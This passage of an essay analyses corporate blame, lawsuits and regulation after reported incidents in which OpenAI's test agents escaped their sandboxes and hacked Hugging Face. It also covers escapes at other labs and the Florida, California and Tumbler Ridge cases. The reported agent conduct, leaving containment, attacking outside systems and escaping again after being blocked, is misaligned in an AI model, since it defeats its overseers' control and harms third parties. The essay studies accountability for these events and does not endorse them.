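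It isn't clear who that executive was. Employees told the Times that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day decisions about security, and that Sam Altman wasn't closely involved. The article doesn't say that Brockman or Stuckey answered the two emails, and it would be unfair to assume that either did. The Times also has a possible conflict of interest because it is suing OpenAI over copyright, a lawsuit it discloses.

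The same article describes how Stuckey responded to one outside warning. In July the security firm Hacktron showed that it could break into OpenAI's systems. Stuckey wrote to its researchers that it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. One irritable message is weak evidence of a company's culture, but employees may notice how managers treat people who bring bad news.

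The emails suggest more strongly than any other published fact that particular people were at fault. If they are accurate and complete, OpenAI isn't really an example of a company whose employees all acted in good faith. The company could still be culpable, because a board may be to blame for letting executives reduce monitoring to move faster.

### Whether the mistake only looks obvious afterwards

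OpenAI's staff can fairly say that everybody now judges the events of May and June knowing what happened in July. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of obscure historical events and told some of them how each had ended. Those who knew an outcome thought it had been more likely than those who didn't, even when he asked them to judge as if they hadn't known. Readers of OpenAI's timeline may likewise overestimate how likely the July events seemed beforehand.

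The strongest evidence for an honest mistake is how responders acted on 5 and 6 July. They took Artifactory offline the day they found the intrusion, cancelled the agents' logins, blocked the flaws they knew about and told the program's maker. People who don't care about a danger don't usually act this way. The agents then got out again through a separate, previously unknown flaw.

OpenAI also had some reason to think that its agents were isolated. Its shorter account of the incident says that it had not enabled internet access or contact between agents in many of the training environments. The account also describes the attack as the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation, so responders had no earlier case to learn from.

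OpenAI and its staff had the earlier escapes as warnings, much as the ferry company had its reports of open doors. Each warning weakens the defence that the danger was clear only in hindsight. That defence is quite strong for 13 May, when apparently nobody saw what the agents were doing, and fairly strong for the team that saw the first escape two weeks later, if it reported what it saw. It is weaker for 27 June. By 7 July, when OpenAI restarted its tests within two days of finding that agents had taken over Artifactory, the company has to rely mainly on the repairs to defend itself.

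The second escape in September is harder to excuse, because by then nobody at OpenAI could have thought that building a sandbox was enough to keep agents inside it. But it happened while the whole company was paying attention, which suggests that containing such agents is difficult even for people who are trying.

On the present evidence, it seems most plausible that the company was negligent. Several people saw alarming things, and OpenAI had no reliable way to get what they saw to someone who could put it together. The company could be negligent in this way even if nobody was wicked or even very careless. A charge of recklessness would require evidence that somebody with the authority to judge the danger had recognised it before the company went ahead.

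### The same failure at other companies

Other companies have also lost control of their models during tests. Google, Meta and Anthropic have all disclosed that models got out of their test environments and attacked other people's computers without the company's knowledge, according to the Times. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that its models had broken into three organisations in misconfigured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The Times described the incidents at Anthropic and Meta as smaller than OpenAI's.

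OpenAI has the most known incidents, about a dozen, and experts told the newspaper that these include the most troubling ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee who now runs a research non-profit, called the problem "in some sense" specific to OpenAI, though he added that other AI companies weren't much better. Companies' counts are hard to compare because a company that searches its records thoroughly will find more incidents than one that doesn't, so a short list may reflect good security or a poor search. Outsiders found some of OpenAI's incidents before the company did.

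Other companies' failures could help OpenAI show that the danger was hard to see, much as the witnesses from other shipping lines helped the ferry company, but only if OpenAI had no special reason to know better. Its own staff had watched its agents escape, so it doesn't matter much that Google's or Meta's staff hadn't.

A common practice is also not necessarily a good one. In 1932 the American judge Learned Hand decided a case about two tugs that had lost their coal barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed the weather forecasts. Few tug owners provided radios then, but Hand held the owner liable because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. If every leading AI company ran dangerous tests in sandboxes that its models could leave, that is a reason to think the industry's standard was too low.

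The shared failure excuses an engineer more than it excuses her employer. A newly hired engineer learns what a normal sandbox looks like from her colleagues and her peers at other companies, and can hardly be expected to invent a better standard by herself. OpenAI is one of the few companies whose practices set that standard. It was also testing models that were unusually good at hacking, so it had more reason than most to ask whether the normal precautions were still enough.

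### Records that would decide between the readings

OpenAI probably holds most of the missing evidence already. These records would do the most to settle what happened:

- Messages from the team that noticed the escape in late May would reveal whether it told anyone. If it reported the escape and a manager ignored it, that manager may be at fault. If it had nobody to report to, the fault looks more like the company's.
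- The incident file for 27 June should contain the on-call staff's reasons, and perhaps whether they had the power to stop a test. It could be the best evidence for or against recklessness.
- The log of earlier alerts would help to test the plea of hindsight. If hundreds of similar alerts had all proved harmless, it was more reasonable to let the test continue.
- The decision to resume tests on 7 July presumably left some trace of who approved it and what they had read about May and June.
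- The complete emails between the two employees and the executives would establish who received the warnings, how specific they were and whether anyone looked into them.

Some of what OpenAI and its staff knew may become public. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*), and 15 states had told the company to preserve its documents (The Next Web, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to make companies publish records of what engineers asked their agents to do and what the agents did. Such records would have exposed the escapes in May, but they wouldn't show why people at OpenAI let the test continue in June.

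## Regulating and punishing the company

Governments can require an AI company to hold a licence, submit to audits and report accidents without deciding whether it is culpable, just as a food inspector can close a dirty kitchen without deciding who is to blame. Most civil penalties do not require a finding of culpability either. But a court that convicts a company, or orders it to pay punitive damages, also claims that the company deserves condemnation.

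In "The Expressive Function of Punishment" (1965), Feinberg distinguished penalties, such as parking fines, from punishments, such as prison sentences. Both are unpleasant, but only punishments express the community's condemnation. The distinction doesn't depend on the amount of money, since a small fine after a manslaughter conviction expresses condemnation and a billion-dollar civil penalty may not.

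All four views of corporate culpability allow licences, audits and reporting duties, but they differ on punishment. If List and Pettit are right that companies can be moral agents, a court may convict a company that deserves it, and should fit the sentence to the company's own guilt. Individualists have to reject the conviction, but they can support a heavy civil penalty to make carelessness expensive. Strudler's proposal to stop charging corporations with crimes also allows such a penalty.

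Sceptics about good faith may accept corporate punishment, but they worry that executives will settle a case with the shareholders' money and escape scrutiny. People who justify blame by its effects would convict a company if conviction prevented more harm than a cheaper measure. Some would add a rule that protects careful companies.

### Two states sue OpenAI

California and Florida have sued OpenAI over different conduct, and they describe the fault differently. The table lists what each state alleges and wants. No court has found any of the allegations true.

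| | California | Florida |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | 16 November 2026 | 1 June 2026 |
| Defendants | OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 parties not yet named | Five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman |
| Alleged conduct | Testing dangerous models without proper safeguards and misleading the public about safety | Marketing ChatGPT as safe, including to children, while concealing its dangers |
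| Claims | Unfair competition and public nuisance | Four counts of unfair or deceptive trade, plus negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraud (against OpenAI only) and public nuisance |
| Alleged state of mind | OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and "ignored or missed" signs of escape | OpenAI and Altman knew or should have known of the dangers, and consciously disregarded them |
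| Money sought | Up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant, repayment and surrender of profits | Up to $10,000 per wilful violation, and damages, including triple and punitive damages |

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". Attorney General Rob Bonta blames an "internal culture" that put growth and speed ahead of safety. He names no employee as a defendant, though he could later replace the unnamed parties with named people.

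Bonta's wording leaves open how bad the fault was. A company that ignored signs of escape may have been reckless, whereas one that missed them was at most negligent. "Foreseeable" also fits negligence. He can leave this ambiguous because California's unfair competition law generally doesn't require proof of intent. Wilfulness is one factor a judge considers when setting the penalty, along with the seriousness of the misconduct, how long it lasted and the defendant's assets.

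The state also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (NPR) notes that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly. *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (International Business Times UK, 2026) explains that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they aren't 80 confirmed cyberattacks. According to the complaint, as quoted in Legal Reader's *California Files New Lawsuit Against OpenAI After Hugging Face Hack*, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If so, Bonta has accused the company of a bad culture without seeing most of the records that would reveal one.

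Florida's case is mainly about ChatGPT's effects on its users. In its *Complaint* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's Office accuses Altman of "reckless and willful conduct" and of disregarding the risk to human life. It alleges that he personally pushed out the model GPT-4o without enough safety review. According to Fox Business, in *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, safety staff had one week and asked for more time, but Altman overruled them.

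That charge is against someone who allegedly heard a warning and went ahead, so it doesn't depend on any theory of group agents. It also fits the view of the sceptics, who expect to find such a person. If Florida proves it, GPT-4o isn't a case in which a company did harm while everyone acted in good faith. But a request for more time shows only that the staff wanted to check further. To show recklessness, Florida would also need evidence of what they told Altman about the danger.

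Some of Florida's strongest words mean less in law than they do in ordinary use. Under the state's trade-practices law, a violation is "willful" if the defendant knew or should have known that the conduct was unfair or deceptive. A court could therefore find a willful violation based on carelessness, without finding that anyone meant to deceive. The product claims for defective design and failure to warn are strict liability claims, which don't depend on a guilty mind.

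Florida law sets a higher standard for punitive damages, allowing them only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence. It defines gross negligence as conduct so reckless or careless that it amounts to conscious disregard of, or indifference to, other people's safety. Broadly, an employer must pay punitive damages for such conduct by an employee only if the employer knowingly took part, its managers knowingly approved, or it was grossly negligent itself. Evidence against Altman could therefore help the state against the company as well as against him.

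OpenAI responded that California is singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It also said that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI still has to account for the warnings its own staff had, even if other laboratories found the same problem.

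The company has also denied that ChatGPT was responsible for the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which prompted Florida's case. It calls ChatGPT a general-purpose tool that hundreds of millions of people use for legitimate purposes, as Engadget reports in *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*. In three private lawsuits over the same shooting, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT isn't a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. If Florida's courts agreed, the state would lose its two product claims but keep the claims based on carelessness or deception.

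Neither case is close to a verdict. OpenAI moved Florida's suit to a federal court in July, and it returned to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The state then asked for a temporary injunction to restrict the development of new models. Altman may still argue that Florida's courts have no authority over him personally, a defence he expressly reserved, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. If he succeeds, only the company will have to answer for decisions that the state attributes largely to him.

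### Florida's criminal investigation

In April 2026, Florida prosecutors opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI after reading conversations between ChatGPT and Phoenix Ikner, the man accused of the university shooting that killed two people. James Uthmeier, the state's attorney general, alleges that ChatGPT gave Ikner information about weapons and about when and where he would encounter the most people on campus. Under Florida law, anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime is equally guilty of it. According to Mondaq, this rule is the likely basis for a charge.

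The difficulty is intent, because in Florida a helper is ordinarily guilty only if he consciously intended the crime to happen. A shopkeeper doesn't become a murderer when a customer kills someone with a knife he sold, even if he knew that a few of his knives would be used in crimes. Knowing that some chatbot users will be violent is likewise very different from intending this user to shoot people. Prosecutors could look for an offence that requires only recklessness or gross carelessness, but then they would have to show what OpenAI knew about the danger.

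The attribution rules add another obstacle. American courts usually attribute an employee's intention to the company, but perhaps no employee knew about Ikner's conversations, let alone shared his purpose. Pooling what the staff knew wouldn't help much, because it wouldn't create an intention that none of them had.

Prosecutors would have a stronger case if employees had reviewed a particular user's messages. Engadget recounts a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI flagged the account of the alleged shooter in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in 2025 but didn't alert the police. If that is right, an employee or a system at the company had identified a specific user. Failing to report that user would still differ from helping them, and whether it was a crime would depend on whether the law required a report.

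Uthmeier has also called for new criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in criminal activity, as WLRN reports in *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). A law that dropped the need for intent would make prosecution much easier, but the public would learn less about the company from a conviction. If careful and careless companies could both be guilty, a conviction would show only that a chatbot had done something harmful.

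### What the penalties would amount to

If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, California's maximum penalty would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). The actual maximum could differ, because the court will decide at trial what counts as a violation, and California also alleges misleading statements to the public.

How violations are counted can matter more than the penalty for each one. A New Mexico jury found that Meta had committed 75,000 violations, which at $5,000 each came to $375 million. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had set the penalty at only $1,250 per violation, but had counted misleading communications, such as brochures, by the tens of thousands.

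Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the maker of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must find that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently, so the fine requires some fault, but not recklessness.

OpenAI's turnover is uncertain. Its finance chief put annualised revenue at over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News. In September 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported a figure near $70 billion, but a report the month before put it at just over $40 billion. Annualised revenue also projects a recent period over a whole year, so it overstates what a fast-growing company has earned.

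With those cautions, 3 per cent of $20 billion in annual revenue is $600 million, and 3 per cent of $70 billion is $2.1 billion. Either is about 11 days of revenue. OpenAI would take in $400,000 in about 11 minutes at the lower revenue figure and 3 minutes at the higher one. California would have to prove 120,000 violations against each defendant, and win the maximum penalty for every violation, for its penalties to reach $600 million.

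The orders that California wants may therefore cost OpenAI far more than the penalties. In New Mexico, a judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million to remedy a public nuisance, on top of the jury's $375 million. Bonta has also asked for OpenAI's profits from the alleged misconduct, though any profit from testing unreleased models would be hard to calculate.

### Who pays a fine large enough to deter

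In his 1981 article "No Soul to Damn: No Body to Kick", the American legal scholar John Coffee explained why simply raising fines may not work. Suppose a company worth $10 million can gain $1 million by breaking the law. If it has a one in ten chance of being caught, the fine must be at least $10 million to cancel the expected gain. If the chance is any lower, the company can't afford a fine big enough to deter it, a problem Coffee called the deterrence trap.

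An AI company is much richer, but it may also gain much more. If an early release without proper monitoring is worth $2 billion, and the chance that anybody will discover and prove the misconduct is 5 per cent, the fine would have to be $40 billion to deter the company. A company that could raise the money might do so by cutting jobs or charging its customers more, and the managers who chose the early release might already have left with their bonuses.

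A company can treat a small fine as a business expense, but a large one falls on people who did nothing. OpenAI's structure makes this more awkward because one of California's defendants, the OpenAI Foundation, is a charity. In October 2025 the state let OpenAI reorganise after winning concessions meant to keep charitable assets for their intended purpose, according to the California Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). A heavy penalty on the Foundation would take money from that purpose.

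Of the people hurt when a company is punished, shareholders have the weakest complaint. They would have kept the profits if nobody had discovered the wrongdoing, and if fines never reached them, they would have no reason to prefer careful companies. An employee who loses her job because of a release she never heard of has a stronger complaint. The court doesn't condemn her, just as it doesn't condemn the children of a father it jails, but her loss is a reason to prefer a sentence that hurts fewer innocent people.

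Coffee suggested making the company pay in shares. If a company with 900 million shares issued another 100 million to a fund for victims of crime, the fund would own a tenth of the company. Existing owners would lose a tenth of their holdings' value, but the company would still have its cash and could keep paying wages. Managers who held shares would also lose, which would give them a reason to take care.

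Coffee's proposal suits AI companies less well than the ordinary manufacturers he had in mind. AI researchers often receive much of their pay in shares, so dilution would reduce the value of what many good-faith employees hold. And if the state controlled the fund, it would profit whenever the company grew, which would weaken its incentive to restrain the company.

### Whether sanctions change companies

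It is hard to measure whether punishing companies deters them, because governments record only the offences they detect. A crackdown can make misconduct appear to rise when it is falling. In 2016 Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues pooled the results of 58 studies of corporate deterrence. The evidence for punishment alone was weak. Regular inspections combined with advice to the industry looked more promising, and using several measures together looked best.

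Better evidence comes from random inspections. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) compared 409 workplaces in dangerous industries that California's safety agency had picked at random for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that could have been picked but weren't. Injuries fell by 9.4 per cent more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries by 26 per cent more, with no detectable loss of jobs or sales. An inspection can both identify hazards and lead to a fine, so the study doesn't show how much of the effect came from fear of punishment.

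Publicity can also deter. From 2009 the federal workplace safety agency issued press releases about employers whose penalties exceeded a cutoff, usually $40,000. Johnson (2020) compared the areas around workplaces with penalties just above and just below the cutoff, which should otherwise be much alike. After a press release, inspectors found 73 per cent fewer violations at nearby workplaces in the same industry. He estimated that the agency would need 210 more inspections to have the same effect as one press release.

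These results probably apply only partly to AI companies. Inspectors know what a safe saw looks like, but there is no agreement yet on what a safe sandbox for a hacking agent looks like. Workplace injuries are also common enough to count, while the worst AI disasters may have no precedent. And there are only a few leading AI companies, all of which heard about Hugging Face without a press release from a regulator. Still, the studies suggest that a government can improve safety by inspecting often and publishing what it finds, even when the fines are modest.

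### Reports and audits

California's 2025 law on frontier AI relies mostly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The penalty for a violation can reach $1 million, compared with $2,500 in Bonta's lawsuit. But an ordinary loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, so an attack that damages only computer systems might not qualify. This could be one reason Bonta's two main claims use older, more general laws.

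New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a similar design. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and can face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Either state can penalise a company for failing to report without proving that it was reckless. Such a duty would also have given OpenAI a reason to decide in advance who collects reports of escaped agents, because it could only have reported incidents that its staff passed on.

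A reporting duty depends on the company's honesty and attention. Outside audits are the obvious remedy. Illinois's SB 315 concerns such audits, and some members of Congress want independent security audits of the most powerful models, according to CNA. The leading companies have signed a non-binding agreement at the White House to develop AI responsibly.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that the details of an audit law matter a great deal. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported levels just below the legal limit when the true levels were above it. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system, in which a central fund paid the auditors, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and others rechecked some of the auditors' readings. Auditors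 under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants went on to pollute less.

An auditor who depends on a client for next year's work may give it the benefit of every doubt, even while acting in good faith. An AI company creates the same temptation when it chooses and pays its own auditor and can remove what it likes from the published report. Laws like SB 315 should be judged partly by who appoints the auditor and what the auditor may publish. Independent auditors are also hard to find, because few people outside AI companies know enough to audit them, and many of those who do have worked for one or hope to.

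### Monitors, new procedures and personal duties

A court can also punish or correct a company by changing how it works. It may appoint an outside monitor to watch the company for several years and report on whether it has kept its promises. Unlike the researchers OpenAI invited after the Hugging Face attack, a monitor doesn't need the company's goodwill, because the court can require the company to open its files.

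Boeing's case shows what can happen without an independent monitor. Two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. In January 2021 American prosecutors charged the company with conspiring to deceive the aviation regulator, but agreed to drop the charge after three years if it paid about $2.5 billion and reformed its compliance programme. Only $243.6 million of this was a criminal penalty, and most of the rest was compensation. The prosecutors did not require a monitor, partly because they attributed the deception to two technical pilots rather than to senior managers. A jury acquitted one of the pilots in 2022, and the other never stood trial. In May 2024 the Justice Department concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up and enforce the compliance programme it had promised.

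A monitor might have noticed this sooner, though one case can't prove it. The Boeing case also illustrates the sceptics' complaint, because the company admitted responsibility for what two employees had done and nobody went to prison.

Courts can order a company to change how it makes decisions. A judge could require the imagined company, whose three safety teams never compared their warnings, to send every warning to one office with the power to stop a release. This corrects the fault with very little harm to the workforce. It also appeals to people who disagree about corporate guilt. De Haan could see it as restoring the company's ability to respond to moral reasons, while an individualist could see it as instructions to particular people.

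California's lawsuit would similarly force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The state has tried structural change before. Its 2025 agreement with OpenAI required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, Shopifreaks reports in *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico. The attack still happened the following summer. A committee that reviews models may never hear about an alert that an on-call team has dismissed, so a useful order would have to cover how information reaches the committee as well as who sits on it. Judges also know little about AI testing, and a company can formally obey an order while its staff carry on as before.

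Lawmakers can instead give particular executives a duty to prevent the harm. John Park, the president of a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, was convicted and fined $250 because there were rats in a company warehouse. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction in *United States v. Park* (1975). Park had known about the problem and delegated it to others. The prosecution didn't have to prove intent, only that he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and failed to do so. He could have defended himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent it.

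British banking regulators use a milder rule that is easier to defend. Since 2016 each senior manager of a bank has had a written statement of responsibilities, and regulators can penalise a manager who didn't take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in her area. Regulators could similarly require an AI company to name the executive responsible for containing its agents during tests. She would then know her duties in advance, and investigators would know to question her if an agent escaped.

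Such a duty would have been useful at OpenAI, where it is still unclear who, if anyone, was responsible for connecting the escape in May with the alert in June. But a company might give the duty to a scapegoat with an impressive title and too little power, so the law should require that whoever holds it can stop a test. If that person took every reasonable step and the agents escaped anyway, a fair version of the rule would excuse that person, and any remaining blame would have to fall on the company or on nobody.

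## Paying for the harm

Victims can sometimes get compensation even when nobody deserves blame. In 1905 a storm hit Duluth, Minnesota, while the steamship Reynolds was unloading at a dock. Leaving would have been reckless, so the crew kept the ship tied up and replaced the ropes as they wore through. The waves drove the ship against the dock, causing $500 of damage to the dock. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), the Minnesota Supreme Court held that the crew had acted prudently, but that the ship's owner had to pay because it had saved its ship at the dock owner's expense.

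Most claims for compensation require someone to have been at fault. What the victim must prove depends on the type of claim, so only some claims can succeed against an AI company whose staff all took care.

### Claims against a careful company

Under vicarious liability, an employer has to pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, however carefully it chose and trained them. If a technician carelessly switches off a safeguard and people get hurt, the company pays. But the victim has to show that an employee did something wrong, so the rule doesn't help people harmed by the imagined company whose three safety teams each had a weak warning.

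A company can also be negligent itself, and good intentions are no defence. In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), an English farmer built a haystack near his neighbour's cottages. When people warned him that it might catch fire, he said he would chance it. The haystack caught fire and the cottages burned down. His lawyers argued that he had honestly used his best judgment, but the judges held him to the standard of a prudent man.

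Learned Hand, the judge in the case about the tugs without radios, later proposed a test for reasonable care. A defendant should take a precaution if its burden is less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the chance of that harm. A company that never compared its teams' results, when doing so would have been easy, would probably fail this test, even if it was nobody's job to suggest the comparison. A company full of careful people can therefore be negligent if their work was badly organised, but not if the company took every reasonable precaution.

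Under strict liability, a company can have to pay for harm even if its employees acted in good faith and took reasonable care. In *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), a mill owner had hired competent engineers to build a reservoir. The water burst through old mine shafts that he knew nothing about and flooded a neighbour's mine, and the House of Lords made him pay. American courts apply a similar rule to activities such as blasting, which remain highly dangerous even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. Some AI executives describe their own work in much the same way, but a court would have to be willing to put software in the same legal category as blasting.

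Makers of defective products also face strict liability. In practice this can resemble negligence, because American courts often call a design defective only if the maker could reasonably have chosen a safer one.

### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

OpenAI is fighting 41 lawsuits that combine several of these claims. The authorities say that on 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then six people at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had closed her flagged ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police, and it says it learned only after the shooting that she had opened another.

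The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the shooter's conversations a credible threat to real people and urged the company to contact the Canadian police. The first suits, filed in April for seven victims, allege that the company's leaders decided not to, according to Michigan Public (2026). It is unclear how many employees wanted to contact the police. *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims' families suing ChatGPT parent company in California* (CityNews, 2026) includes a statement from an injured girl's mother that puts the number at 12, but *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (Infobae, 2026), a later account of the plaintiffs' case, mentions two.

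Students and staff who were at the school filed thirty more suits on 2 September. These also allege that the global affairs team, which handles OpenAI's public relations, overruled the investigators, and that Sam Altman approved the decision. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that one complaint makes this claim "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiff believes it but doesn't claim to know it first-hand. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that the team's head, Chris Lehane, was involved, and denied that public relations played any part. The suits name OpenAI and Altman as defendants, but not Lehane.

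British Columbia's government and the local school district sued OpenAI on 21 September. Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI* lists their claims as negligence, aiding and abetting a mass shooting, and liability for a defective product. The plaintiffs want OpenAI to pay for a new school, among other things. Premier David Eby had earlier blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation with the victims, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

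Where the case is heard could affect what the plaintiffs receive more than any theory of blame. Their lawyers told CityNews that Canada caps damages for pain and suffering at about 470,000 Canadian dollars, and that parents of a wrongfully killed child usually recover nothing under British Columbia's law. OpenAI wants the case moved to British Columbia. *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US* (Capriel, 2026) reports that the province wants the case to stay in the United States, arguing that the chat logs and the records of the company's review are there. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley is due to hear the arguments in California on 17 December 2026.

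On 18 November OpenAI and Altman asked the judge to dismiss all the suits. They argue that conversations with a chatbot are protected speech, that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, and that they had no duty to warn the police. In 1976 California's Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist may have to protect someone a patient threatens to kill, but OpenAI says it isn't a therapist. According to Infobae, OpenAI also says that none of the more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school.

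The judge could rule for OpenAI on the duty to warn without deciding whether anyone there behaved well. If there was such a duty, the plaintiffs would also have to show that a call in June 2025 would probably have prevented a shooting eight months later. The province's complaint alleges only that a call "could have" prevented it.

If the plaintiffs' account of Tumbler Ridge is true, somebody at OpenAI was culpable, because they heard a serious warning and overruled it to protect the company's image. Vicarious liability would then be enough to make OpenAI pay. OpenAI says its staff applied a threshold for contacting the police and concluded that the user didn't meet it. They may have done so in good faith, but the company could still be negligent if the threshold was unreasonably high.

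### Punitive damages and apologies

Culpability matters again when plaintiffs seek punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish a defendant and deter others. Courts normally award them only for malice, recklessness or similarly bad conduct. The plaintiffs in the September suits want them for OpenAI's alleged "reckless disregard for public safety", according to *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026).

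California allows punitive damages only on clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Malice includes despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety. For a company to owe punitive damages, an officer, a director or a manager with real authority over policy must have committed the misconduct, authorised it or approved it afterwards. This requirement closely matches the individualist view. If California law applies, the plaintiffs' allegation about who overruled the investigators may decide whether they get punitive damages, even if it makes no difference to their compensation.

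A California appeals court loosened this requirement slightly in *Romo v. Ford Motor Co.* (2002), a case about a Ford Bronco that rolled over and killed three members of a family. The court held that Ford couldn't avoid liability by making decisions through layers of committees, and that the family didn't have to tie the malice to one particular officer. But the jury still had to infer that people with authority somewhere in the hierarchy had consciously disregarded the danger. (The award was later cut from $290 million to about $24 million.) A company that was reckless only because its rules kept knowledge and decisions apart would probably avoid punitive damages.

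An apology also raises the question of blame, because a company that did nothing wrong cannot truthfully say "we wronged you." The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We expect him to feel worse than a bystander, and perhaps to want to do something for the parents, but he has no wrong to confess. A blameless AI company could owe its victims money, an explanation and an expression of regret, but not an admission of guilt.

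Altman apologised in April for not alerting the police about the account. Eby called the apology "grossly insufficient", and the injured girl's mother called it "empty". OpenAI's lawyers now argue that the company had no duty to alert the police. The apology and the legal argument are consistent, since people can have moral duties that no court enforces, but the families may reasonably wonder what Altman was admitting. British Columbia's Apology Act prevents plaintiffs from using an apology as proof of fault, even if it admits fault, so that fear of a lawsuit doesn't keep people silent. This protection makes apologies less risky, which may also make them less convincing.

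### Europe's new rules for defective software

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, including software used over the internet. This settles one of the questions in the Tumbler Ridge cases for EU courts. The directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and earlier products stay under rules from 1985.

A claimant must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. She doesn't have to show that anyone was careless, as Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. For AI, a court can consider how the system keeps learning after release.

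Proving a defect in a large AI model could be almost impossible for an outsider, so courts can order the company to disclose evidence. If it refuses, they presume the product was defective. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) describes Germany's version, which also lets courts demand evidence from third parties such as suppliers. Not every country has its version ready. Spain's was still at an early stage in October 2026, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

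Companies can still defend themselves by showing that they never put the product on the market, or that the defect resulted from obeying the law. They can also argue that the defect appeared after the sale, but not if it came from their own software updates or from a failure to supply a necessary safety update, as Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) points out.

The most important defence for a good-faith company is that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific knowledge at the time. Member states may exclude this defence. Where they keep it, a company must show more than that its own staff didn't know about the defect. The defence would almost certainly fail for the company that never combined its three warnings, because its own files contained the evidence.

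The directive also leaves large gaps. Only human beings can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that it doesn't cover, for instance, money a customer loses because an AI agent made a bad trade. Hugging Face couldn't have used it either, since it is a company and the agents that attacked it were being tested internally rather than serving customers. It also isn't clear that a failure to call the police makes a chatbot defective, since the failure is in what the company did with its information.

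National negligence laws still apply in these gaps. In Italy, courts can now presume that an AI system caused the harm unless the defendant proves otherwise, and victims can sue the insurer directly, according to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament disagree about whether to revive separate EU rules on AI liability.

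### Harm larger than the company

No liability rule can make a company pay more than it has. If a company with $100 billion in assets causes $1 trillion of harm, its victims recover at most a tenth of their losses. After human extinction, nobody would be left to sue. This limit can also give a company less reason to be careful, a problem Steven Shavell analysed in "The Judgment Proof Problem" (1986).

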